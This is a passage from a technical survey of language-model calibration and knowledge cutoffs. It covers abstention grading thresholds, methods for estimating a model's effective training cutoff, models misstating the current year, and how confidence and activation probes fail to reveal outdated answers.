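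An abstention reward trains a confidence threshold into the model that may not match the prompt's instructions. Jha and colleagues told their models to answer only if certain, but with an abstention reward of r = 0.3, training rewarded any answer with more than a 65% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose instructing the model, in the test itself, to answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

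The threshold t determines the penalty. If an error loses k points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). Setting this equal to t gives k = t/(1 − t), so the penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The first version of the paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, which must be a slip, because a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds. The difference matters for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, which has an expected score of 0.1 with a penalty of 2 and −0.2 with a penalty of 3.

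At t = 0 there is no penalty for wrong answers, so the test rewards guessing, as most tests do. A test that uses several values of t can also check whether a model behaves as if it were calibrated, without asking it to state its confidence as a number. As t rises, the model should answer less often and more accurately, and at least 90% of the answers it gives at t = 0.9 should be correct.

This kind of grading is closely related to RLCR. Multiplying the scores by 1 − t means that a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, a correct answer then earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one earns −q²/2. Doubling these gives 2q − q² and −q², which are the RLCR rewards for correct and wrong answers. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, whereas an abstention reward trains it for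 one. This may be why Damani and colleagues got an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA from a model trained with an abstention reward and then asked for its confidence, compared with 0.03 from RLCR.

Kalai and colleagues want these rules applied to the main tests of ability, because separate tests of hallucination get too little attention. They cite the *2025 AI Index* report, which found that such tests "have struggled to gain traction". AA-Omniscience partly follows these rules by penalizing errors, but its prompt gives no numerical threshold. Artificial Analysis also no longer uses the combined index in its overall ranking.

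There are reasonable objections to the proposal. The choice of the threshold t can decide which model ranks first, as it would for Claude Fable 5.1 and a more cautious rival on AA-Omniscience, and no single value suits both pub trivia and drug doses. Publishing results at several thresholds would help but complicate the leaderboard. Models may also fail to act on the rules, as the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often did when an error lost them two points. Developers have a commercial reason to be wary of the proposal, because customers may prefer a chatbot that always answers.

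Three categories are also too few to cover many honest answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. Under these rules, each would have lost points, and "I don't know" would have scored 0. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true and fairly informative, but the rules have no score for it.

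## Where a model's knowledge ends and what date it assumes

A model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff, and rewarding the model for honest uncertainty doesn't add to that knowledge. Developers publish a cutoff date, but a model may know much less about the year before it than about earlier years. The model also has to assume a current date, and that assumption can be wrong.

### Release dates and reported cutoffs

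A model's release date is the day its developer makes it available. If the weights don't change afterwards, the model can't have learned anything from after that date, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. The reported cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. For a given source, the effective cutoff is the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge, so it can differ from one source to another.

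Anthropic's cutoffs for reliable knowledge and training data can be months apart. Its documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*, which also covers other models, lists a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, although Anthropic trained that model on data up to July 2025. The gap is probably because people keep writing about an event for months or years, so data that ends in July contains relatively little about events in June, perhaps too little for the model to retain.

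For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. Anthropic also lists June 2026 for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A later version of the same overview replaces Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 and still lists June 2026 for all four models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as both dates for the previous Fable model.

Other developers usually publish a single date. A blogger who checked the developers' documentation in June 2026 for *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) found 1 December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and January 2025 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since then. The gaps below run from the end of the month where the developer gives only a month:

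| Model | Release date | Reported cutoff | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 1 December 2025 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | January 2025 | 16 |

A newer model can have an earlier training cutoff than an older one. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out almost a month after GPT-5.5, but its training data ends ten months earlier. It has the same cutoff as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025.

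Published dates can also conflict. The blogger lists August 2025 as the reliable cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 as its training data cutoff, but Anthropic gives August 2025 as the training data cutoff on its help page. Paleka and colleagues add that some developers' dates may cover only pretraining, while the preference data they use afterwards are more recent and can reveal a little about later events.

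Claude Fable 5.1 came out on the day John Ternus became Apple's chief executive. Its training data end after the announcement of his appointment but before he took over, so they probably describe him as the next chief executive. To name him as the current one without searching, the model must have retained the announcement and must assume that the date he took over has passed.

### Matching a model to a version of Wikipedia

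In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and a way to measure it. They took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, or 85 versions per article. If a model's training text contained the March 2020 version of an article, the model should predict that wording better than the wording of earlier or later versions.

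They measured this with perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Researchers also use that mean as a confidence score for answers. If the mean is 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

Two versions of an article usually share most of their text. Suppose 10 of the first 512 tokens differ, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.5 in the version it learned from and 0.05 in the other version. The other version's perplexity is then only about 5% higher. For a single article, a difference that small could easily be chance, so the researchers averaged over thousands of articles.

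For each month, Cheng and colleagues calculated the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every article, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results, and averaged the rest. They then rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1 and took the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff. The result was stable with as few as 100 articles per month, but not with 50. The rescaling hides how much a model's perplexity varies between months, because even an almost flat curve is stretched to run from 0 to 1. They advise reading the effective cutoff as a spread of dates, since some curves have a wide, shallow minimum.

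The method worked well on three models trained entirely on the Pile, an open dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. All three had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from around that month. RedPajama, an open model whose training data include a March 2023 copy, best matched versions from mid-2019. Anyone relying on that copy's date would have thought the model's knowledge of Wikipedia was almost four years more recent than it was.

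### Why old text outweighs new text

To explain the mismatch, Cheng and colleagues indexed almost 4 trillion tokens of training data from several models and searched for text that resembled the Wikipedia articles. They matched each passage to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023, and perplexity was lowest around the months with the most copies.

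One cause is that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. Most of the models in the study learned largely from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a new collection of web pages every few months. A collection from 2023 can include Wikipedia text from as early as 2016, partly because other websites have copied its articles. The developers of Falcon-RW, another open model, excluded Wikipedia's own site from their data, yet the model best matched Wikipedia as it was around January 2020.

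The other cause is incomplete removal of duplicates. Developers try to delete repeated text before training, but their programs miss many near-copies and some exact ones. In C4, a widely used dataset, Cheng and colleagues found two documents that differed only in their spacing. An old version of a Wikipedia article can therefore appear many times in the training data, while the latest version appears only once in the official copy of Wikipedia. Pretraining fits a model to how often text occurs, so the old copies can outweigh the new one.

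The Pile avoided this problem because it contains relatively little Common Crawl text and, by design, includes its copy of Wikipedia three times. Pythia, one of the models trained on it, also has a version trained on the Pile with duplicates removed. That version no longer matched March 2020 sharply, and its effective cutoff was earlier, because removing duplicates took out the repeated Wikipedia text and gave older web text more influence.

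Perplexity measures how familiar a text's wording is to a model, which isn't quite the same as whether the model knows the facts. A model may have learned about a 2022 election from news reports and still have lower perplexity on the 2019 version of a politician's Wikipedia article than on a later one. The date estimated from Wikipedia also doesn't carry over to other sources. Cheng and colleagues ran a separate test on New York Times articles, and for the models they could test, perplexity began to rise with articles from early 2020, about when the models' web data ended.

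The method requires token probabilities, and checking the explanation requires the training data. Marc Marone says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the team also analysed some closed models but could not verify those findings. The open models in the main study date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap in today's leading models is unknown.

### Finding the cutoff with questions about the news

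A test for closed models has to rely on their answers. For *LLMLagBench* (2025), Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items published from 2021 to 2025, had a language model write about 8,400 questions about them, and chose 1,713 by hand, or about seven for each week. They kept questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as the date a particular actor died. The prompt tells models to write "I don't know" if they don't know, and a grading model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer.

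The researchers then put the scores in order of date and used an algorithm to find where the average drops. It looks for the break dates that minimise

(misfit within each segment) + (penalty × number of breaks)

An extra break always reduces the misfit, so without the penalty the algorithm would add one for every chance fluctuation. The number of breaks doesn't have to be fixed in advance, so the method can detect a gradual loss of knowledge as several steps.

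Many models had more than one break. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The last drop is close to Anthropic's reported cutoff of January 2025, but the first suggests that the model's knowledge was already getting patchier almost two years earlier. The dates below, from Pęzik and colleagues, include what each model said when they asked for its cutoff:

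| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Breaks in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
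| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the separate breaks may correspond to different stages of training, such as a first round of pretraining that ended in early 2023 and a later update with less data. That seems doubtful for the break in February 2023. Eleven models from nine developers have their first break in the week of 19 or 26 February, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training at the same time. A change in the questions' difficulty or a source of text that many developers share would explain the coincidence better. The questions can't have become too hard for every model, though, because Grok-4 and GPT-4o show no drop at that point.

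Declining to answer also lowers a model's score, so a model trained to decline questions about recent events could appear to know less than it does. The researchers therefore recorded how often each model declined. After its last break, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions. gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% and averaged 0.19 out of 2, so its low score must come mostly from wrong answers. The two models differ far more in how often they decline questions beyond their knowledge than in whether they can answer them.

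### Asking a model for its cutoff

Models are unreliable when asked for their own training cutoff. Of the 23 models in the comparison by Pęzik and colleagues whose developers had published a cutoff date, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer did and six gave the same date. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was almost three years.

A model has no record of when its training took place. It generates a cutoff date as it does any other answer, from patterns in its training text and the prompt. Text from the last months before the cutoff is relatively scarce, which could bias the answer toward an earlier date. Models may also repeat what other chatbots have written about themselves. Both gpt-oss models and OpenChat 3.5 gave September 2021 as their cutoff, which is the actual cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. They may have learned the date from that chatbot's replies,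 many of which are on the web.

Some developers put the cutoff in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)*, Alibaba does this for its recent Qwen models, whose maintainers warn that models often give the wrong cutoff when asked. A model can then copy the correct date from its prompt, but this is no evidence about the model's knowledge. All four Llama models in the comparison gave Meta's date, yet their scores on news questions had fallen at least three months before that date.

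A date in the prompt can also change which facts a model states. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose reported cutoff is October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that they had met on 15 November. The model may have learned about later events and normally withheld them. But newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October, so it could also have guessed the date, and Paleka and colleagues say they can't tell which happened.

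### The year implied by verb tense

Verb tense gives a less direct clue to when a model's data end. People write "In 1960 there was", but "In 2060 there will". In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave base models the words "In [year] there" for a range of years and compared the probabilities of the next word. They defined the current year implied by tense as the first year y for which

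p_y(was, were) < p_y(is, are, will)

These five words accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average, so little was lost by ignoring the rest. The researchers tested 13 base models and compared the results with the perplexity method from *Dated Data*. These are five of the 13:

| Base model | End of training data | Year implied by tense | Lowest perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
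| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | 2019 | March 2020 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | February or March 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

Across all 13 models, the year implied by tense missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. Most of the difference comes from newer models. The perplexity method was off by only six months for the five models trained on the Pile, but by about four years for the other eight.

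Perplexity dates RedPajama to June 2019, four years before its data end, because old versions of Wikipedia dominate those data. Cheng and colleagues set out to reveal this problem, so the gap doesn't make perplexity a worse measure of what a model knows. Tense is better for estimating when a model's training text ends, while perplexity is better for finding which version of a source had the most influence. A reader worried about outdated answers needs to know that version at least as much as the end date.

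The tense a model prefers seems to follow from simple frequencies in its training text. Ai2 trained its OLMo2 models in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more selective one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases of the form "In [year] there" followed by a verb, and the counts implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage's text and 2024 for the second's. The tenses the two models used implied 2021 and 2022 after the first stage, and 2023 and 2024 after the second.

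Tense was a much poorer guide when the prompt named an event instead of a year. OLMo2's training data end in December 2023, before the 2026 Winter Olympics, yet the models preferred the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". They had learned which tense usually follows a number such as 2026, but they didn't apply this to an event scheduled for that year.

### The year a model states

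A model's answer to "What is the current year?" comes from a different part of its training. Given ten prompts that led it to state a year, the base version of OLMo2-1B answered 2011 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised finetuning, it answered all ten with 2023, the most common year in the finetuning examples, and the average probability of the stated year rose from about 6% to 60%.

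To test whether the examples determined the year the model gave, the researchers repeated the finetuning with every year in the examples shifted by a fixed number. When they added 200 years, the model gave the current year as 2223. Finetuning can therefore make a model much more confident about the date without giving it any information about when someone is using it.

A model is released after its training data ends, so if it assumed the current date was its cutoff, it would be wrong whenever the public used it. If the prompt doesn't give the date, the model's best guess is some months after the cutoff.

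Models don't always make that allowance. In a November 2025 post that van Adrichem and colleagues cite, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a model that "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and kept inventing reasons why he must be trying to trick it. The software developer Simon Willison had reported a related failure two months earlier. When he asked Nano Banana, an image model from Google, about events in December 2024, it replied that this date was in the future, even though its documented cutoff was June 2025. These single anecdotes show that a model can assume a date before its own cutoff and that a user's correction may not change it, but they don't show how common the problem is.

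### Telling a model what year it is

Developers can put the date in the system prompt, as Meta does with its Llama 3 models. van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by telling models that the current year was one of 351 years between 1900 and 2250. They then checked whether the year the model stated and the year implied by its verb tenses matched the one in the prompt:

| Model | Stated year matches | Year implied by tense matches |
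|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| OLMo2-1B, finetuned with a year in the system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The contrast is clearest in the finetuned OLMo2-1B, which had learned from examples to use the year in its system prompt. It stated the right year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7% and always implied a year between 2019 and 2030. The larger Qwen model did much better on tense, but size doesn't reliably help, since Gemma 3 27B failed to state the right year in more than half of cases. Years such as 1900 and 2250 are also an unusually severe test, because a chatbot normally has to allow for a difference of only a year or two.

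Editing the weights directly didn't solve the problem either. The researchers edited OLMo2-1B to change the year it stated, but the tenses it used hardly changed. A separate edit to its tenses moved the year they implied to within six years of the target in all eight cases, but the model still stated 2022 or 2023. They conclude that models have no single, consistent representation of the current year.

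The study measures only stated years and verb tenses, so it doesn't show whether a date in the prompt improves factual answers. A model that gets the date right can still fail to name Apple's current chief executive, because it would also have to connect the date with its knowledge that Ternus was due to take over on 1 September, then answer in the present tense.

### Telling a model to ignore what came later

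Researchers sometimes want a model to answer as if its training data had ended earlier. For example, to test whether a model can forecast events, they may ask it to predict the result of a past election using only what was known beforehand. The model still has the later information and has to avoid using it.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* with three sets of questions. The first asks directly about events after the artificial cutoff, the second asks for definitions of words whose meanings have changed, and the third asks about things that later events affected indirectly. In an invented example of the third kind, a model told that its knowledge ends in December 2019 might be asked to predict the number of airline passengers in 2020. A forecast of a sudden collapse would suggest that it used its knowledge of the pandemic.

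In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran one of the original prompts on three models and compared it with a longer version. The longer version tells the model to restate its cutoff in a sentence, then to recall relevant facts from before that date, and only then to answer. Each cell below gives the success rate with the original prompt, followed by the rate with the longer one:

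| Model | Events | Word meanings | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1%, 80.3% | 68.5%, 68.8% | 39.0%, 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7%, 74.3% | 66.8%, 71.1% | 50.5%, 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.7%, 78.8% | 66.6%, 68.3% | 61.6%, 70.2% |

The original prompt clearly has some effect. For events and indirect effects, Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all three models answered correctly without a cutoff, so a model that ignored the instruction would score close to zero on them. But later knowledge still affected between a fifth and a third of the answers about events, and more of the answers about indirect effects. The longer prompt helped most with indirect effects, where a model has to recognise that something it knows is relevant before it can leave it out.

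Asking for step-by-step reasoning often made results worse. It lowered GPT-4o's success rate on indirect effects from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads the model to bring up later events, which influence its answer.

They also tested Llama 3.3 on 900 historical events, asking whether each had ever occurred and setting the cutoff zero to nine years before the event. The success rate was 72.0% with the original prompt and 89.5% with the longer one. But the right answer to every question was "no", so a model that answered "no" whenever the prompt mentioned a cutoff would have scored 100%. Questions about events from before the cutoff would show how much of the improvement comes from separating earlier knowledge from later knowledge, and how much from a greater tendency to answer "no".

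## Why confidence does not reveal an outdated answer

A fact can change after a model's cutoff, but the model's confidence in its answer stays where training left it. As an illustration, suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to many answers about who holds which job, and 90% of those answers are right at the cutoff. Suppose also that 20% of these facts change each year. After 18 months, the share still right is

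0.9 × 0.8^1.5 ≈ 0.64

while the confidence is still 0.9. A model with an ECE of 0 at its cutoff now has an ECE of about 0.26.

The calculation assumes that every job is equally likely to change hands in any year, which is unrealistic because of elections and fixed terms. It also assumes that changes are as likely where the model was right as where it was wrong, that nobody returns to an old job, and that no wrong answer becomes right by luck. Confidence stays at 0.9 only if the prompt stays the same and the model has no search. The calculation also requires the model's knowledge to be current up to the cutoff. If the 90% accuracy applies to the world a year before the cutoff, because older text dominates the training data, accuracy 18 months after the cutoff is only about 0.52.

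Mohsin and colleagues define the staleness of a fact as the probability that it is outdated when someone asks, given that it was true at the cutoff. In the example, staleness after 18 months is 1 − 0.8^1.5, or about 28%.

Confidence also becomes worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as answers go out of date. Model C, the hypothetical model that gave 0.95 to 60 answers and 0.325 to the other 40, had 70 right answers and an AUROC of 0.86. If 28% of the right answers in each group go out of date, about 50 are still right and the AUROC falls to 0.71. Only 41 of the 60 most confident answers are still right, down from 57.

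### One correction for all questions

A developer could measure the model's accuracy again after 18 months and lower every confidence of 0.9 to 0.64. This works only if all the facts change at the same rate. Suppose half the questions are about birthplaces, which never change, and half are about football coaches, 40% of whom leave each year. After 18 months the model answers 90% of the birthplace questions correctly, but only 0.9 × 0.6^1.5, or about 42%, of the coach questions. Overall accuracy is 66%, so the correction lowers every 0.9 to 0.66. ECE returns to 0, but the model is now underconfident by 24 points on birthplaces and overconfident by 24 points on coaches.

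Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both have this problem because they use only the original confidence, which is 0.9 in both cases. The correction also goes out of date. Three years after the cutoff, overall accuracy is about 55%, so the corrected confidence of 0.66 is too high.

A separate correction for each kind of fact would do better. If r is the share of such facts that change each year and t is the time since the cutoff in years, the corrected confidence is

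q × (1 − r)^t

This gives 0.90 for the birthplaces and 0.42 for the coaches. It needs the current date and a good estimate of r, and a model may have neither. It also gives 0.42 to every coach, including those still in the job, so it can identify a risky kind of question but not which answers are out of date.

### New events and changed facts

Models handle events after the cutoff somewhat better, because they more often decline to answer. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on events from 2015 to April 2025. A language model wrote more than 17,000 questions in English from news articles and other sources cited on Wikipedia's year-by-year pages. Accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022 but dropped for events from 2023 onwards. Most of the models also declined to answer noticeably more of the questions about those later events.

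The models' reported cutoffs ran from 2023 to August 2024, so the last period mixes events from before and after them. The effect of the cutoff is still clear when two OpenAI models are compared. GPT-4.1, with data up to mid-2024, beat GPT-4o, with data up to October 2023, by 14 points on all events but by only 2 points on events before 2023. When a model declines to answer, that isn't a reliable sign that the event is new. Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, declined unusually many questions about events well before its cutoff.

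Almeida and colleagues told the question writer to use the past tense and avoid information that keeps changing. Their test therefore covers new events but not changed facts. The weights of a 2024 model don't contain the result of a 2025 election, so the model will probably spread its probability over several candidates. When a fact has changed, however, the weights still contain the old answer.

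On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished its districts and redrew almost all of its wards, the smallest administrative units. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked seven small models that had not learned of the reform about wards where both the ward and the province had changed. The models were right at most 1% of the time and gave the old answer 88–95% of the time, so at most 12% of any model's answers could have been "I don't know". Where neither the ward nor the province had changed, they were right 73–91% of the time.

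Many of these questions were multiple choice, which discourages abstention, and the two studies used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive. A proper test would ask the same models about both new events and changed facts, using the same question format.

### Stale answers and invented ones

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) conducted the most direct study of whether confidence reveals an outdated answer, *The Geometry of Forgetting*. They wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies, each about a particular year from 2010 to 2026. Wikidata, a public database, supplied the dates on which each person or company took over. Six instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024, answered the questions.

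The researchers counted a fact as changed if the right answer for the year in the question took over after the model's cutoff. They then sorted the models' answers by comparing them with the full list of past and present holders. Adding up their counts for the six models gives:

| Fact | Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Holder at the cutoff | 396 | 13% |
| Changed | Earlier holder | 454 | 15% |
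| Changed | Nobody on the list | 2,139 | 72% |
| Unchanged | Correct | 2,615 | 15% |
| Unchanged | Earlier holder | 1,903 | 11% |
| Unchanged | Other wrong answer | 12,473 | 73% |

(The table leaves out about 5% of the answers, which the researchers excluded or put in other categories.)

When a fact had changed, these models usually named someone who had never held the position. Outdated answers made up only 28% of the total. That share is probably larger in models that know more. Gemma 2 9B, which had the most correct answers on unchanged facts, gave almost as many outdated names as invented ones.

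Entropy, which is higher when a model is less sure of its next token, averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated answers that named an earlier holder, and 2.93 for invented ones. The models were on average less sure of these outdated answers than of correct ones, but the two groups overlapped a lot. About 31% of the outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if entropy were no guide at all. Flagging answers above the 80th percentile of entropy caught more than twice as many outdated answers as chance would, but still only 45% of them.

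The 1.99 average covers only people who had left their positions before the model's cutoff, such as Thomas Tuchel, whom Llama 2 named as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It leaves out people who still held their positions at the cutoff, as Tim Cook would for a model with data up to January 2026. One would expect models to be surer of those names, since the latest training text supports them.

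### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues also tested whether various signals could separate changed facts from unchanged ones, using only questions about years after each model's cutoff. Averaged over the six models, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.53 and semantic entropy 0.54. Probes that predict correctness or semantic entropy from the activations did little better, and no method of this kind averaged more than 0.57.

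The researchers then trained a linear probe directly on the labels "changed" and "unchanged" and tested it on unseen facts. With the restriction to later years, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.95, depending on the model. Without that restriction, it was 0.94 to 0.98, partly because the probe could use the year in the question. For example, the answer to a question about 2015 can't be someone who took over after a 2022 cutoff.

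Comparing models with different cutoffs tests whether the probe detects something about the model and not just the question. Suppose a club replaced its coach in 2023. The coach is a changed fact for Llama 2, whose data end in September 2022, but not for Qwen2.5, whose data end in June 2024. Both models received identical prompts about such facts, and each model's own probe scored its activations. Across twelve pairs of models, the probability that the model with the earlier cutoff scored higher ranged from 0.975 to 0.998.

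This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two models in each pair have different probes as well as different weights. Llama 2's probe learned from labels that count the 2023 changes as changes, unlike the labels for Qwen2.5's probe. The scores could therefore differ in the expected direction even if both models represented the club in much the same way.

Some of the prompts were probably also in the probes' training data. The researchers held out a fifth of the facts for testing, about 700 questions, but one comparison used 985. A more convincing check would use only held-out facts and include a Qwen2.5 probe trained on labels for an arbitrary earlier date, such as September 2022. If that probe worked just as well, the original result would not show that the original probe detects the model's own cutoff.

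### What the probe can be reading

A model's activations depend only on its weights and its prompt. If a club dismisses its coach a month after the cutoff, the activations are the same as they would have been if he had stayed, so no probe can detect the dismissal itself, regardless of how the probe was trained.

A probe can detect signs that a change was likely. For example, coaches tend to leave sooner than owners. A prime minister may have been near the end of a term at the cutoff, or a company may already have announced a successor. The probe may also detect whether the model has a well-supported name for the position.

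The kind of position alone could account for much of the probe's success. As an invented example, suppose half the questions are about coaches, 80% of whom have changed, and half are about owners, 20% of whom have changed. A detector that only recognises questions about coaches would have an AUROC of 0.80. The researchers did not compare their probe with a simple rule based on the kind of position and the year. The year matters even when every question concerns a time after the cutoff, because more positions have changed hands by 2026 than by 2023.

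The probe is therefore best understood as a forecast of how likely a fact is to change. It can still help decide, for example, when a model should search. It resembles the separate correction for each kind of fact, except that it learns the rates of change from examples. But it should give similar scores to two coaches who had the same prospects at the cutoff, even if only one has since left.

Another experiment in the paper supports a more modest reading. For each of five models, the researchers found the direction that separates its average activations for outdated answers about heads of government from those for correct ones. Steering in this direction lowered the score of the outdated name in all five. The researchers conclude that the direction reflects competition between possible holders of the office "rather than staleness specifically". Removing it from Llama 2 changed none of the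 300 answers they tested, so the model seems to make little use of it when answering.

### Whether confidence is blind to change

Elbadry and colleagues claim that any method based on correctness or uncertainty is "blind to drift by construction", where drift means that a fact has changed. They base this on the weights of their probe for changed facts, which are almost perpendicular to those of probes for correctness and uncertainty, with cosines of at most 0.14. They also removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and trained a new probe for changed facts, whose AUROC was almost the same as the original's. This is good evidence that the original probe does not just detect correctness.

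It doesn't follow that a measure of correctness must miss changed facts. If a model names the old coach, its answer is wrong, so a perfect detector of wrong answers would flag it. Perfect detection would still have looked poor in this test, because the models were right on only 15% of the unchanged facts. Suppose a detector gives every right answer a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer 0. All the answers about changed facts get 0, but so do 85% of the answers about unchanged ones. Its AUROC for finding changed facts would be

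0.15 + 0.85/2 ≈ 0.58

This is barely above the 0.57 of the best method that didn't train on changed facts. (The 15% is the share across all questions and may differ for those about later years.) If a model were right on 90% of the unchanged facts, the same perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.95. The near-chance results therefore partly reflect how few facts these small models got right.

Confidence has the same basic limit as the probe, because an event after the cutoff changes neither the weights nor the prompt. A model could still, in principle, state lower confidence for positions that often change hands, and be calibrated on average months later. It would need to have an estimate of how old its information is, and training would have to reward it for lowering its confidence accordingly. Most of the calibration training described earlier scores the model against answer keys that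 do not change, so it does not reward this adjustment.

### When the model has learned about the change

A model can also give an outdated answer about something that changed before its cutoff. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models on the Vietnamese reform. At least 20 had learned about it, meaning they gave the new province for at least half of a set of old addresses when the question mentioned the reform. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the addresses. Those 14 gave only the old province in 14% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model.

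Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question was often enough to get the new province, and six of the 20 models then reached 100%. But Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the new province alone for 20% of the addresses when the question included a date and for 78% when it mentioned the reform.

These models did not all give readers the same impression. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2% of its answers to plain questions, but in 70% it gave the old province and then mentioned the change. Someone who read one of those answers in full would learn that the address is out of date, but a program that extracts the first province named would record the old one.

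Naming an abolished district in a question about a ward may prompt a model to answer with the province from before the reform. Phan and Nguyen therefore asked about wards by their new names, using names that had also existed before the reform. With these questions, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 85–93% of cases, so the wording of the earlier questions probably explains much of their earlier behaviour. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names and Haiku 5.5 for 49%.

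Where the date appeared in the prompt also mattered. When today's date was in the system prompt and reasoning was off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. When reasoning was on and the question gave the date with "as of", seven of eight models never gave only the old province. These comparisons come from single runs over 80 addresses, and the researchers planned them after seeing their first results.

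A date can also make a model change answers that should stay the same. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 lost 18 to 21 points of accuracy on wards whose province had not changed, because they placed many of these wards in a neighbouring province.

Phan and Nguyen recorded answers but not confidence, though they cite related work that used token probabilities. Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested four base models on changes of office holder. In 4–10% of the changes they kept for analysis, the model scored the older holder higher than the newer one, even though it could still recall the newer one. Adding a one-line date to the start of the prompt reversed 61–81% of these cases. A model can therefore assign a higher token probability to the older of two names it has learned. This is probably because more of the training text supports the older name, as Cheng and colleagues found for old versions of Wikipedia,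 but nobody has tested this on the Vietnamese reform.

An outdated answer should be easier to detect from inside the model if the fact changed before the training cutoff than if it changed afterward, because the weights contain evidence of the earlier change. A simple way to look for that evidence is to ask the same question with and without a date and compare the answers.

### Whether a later cutoff helps

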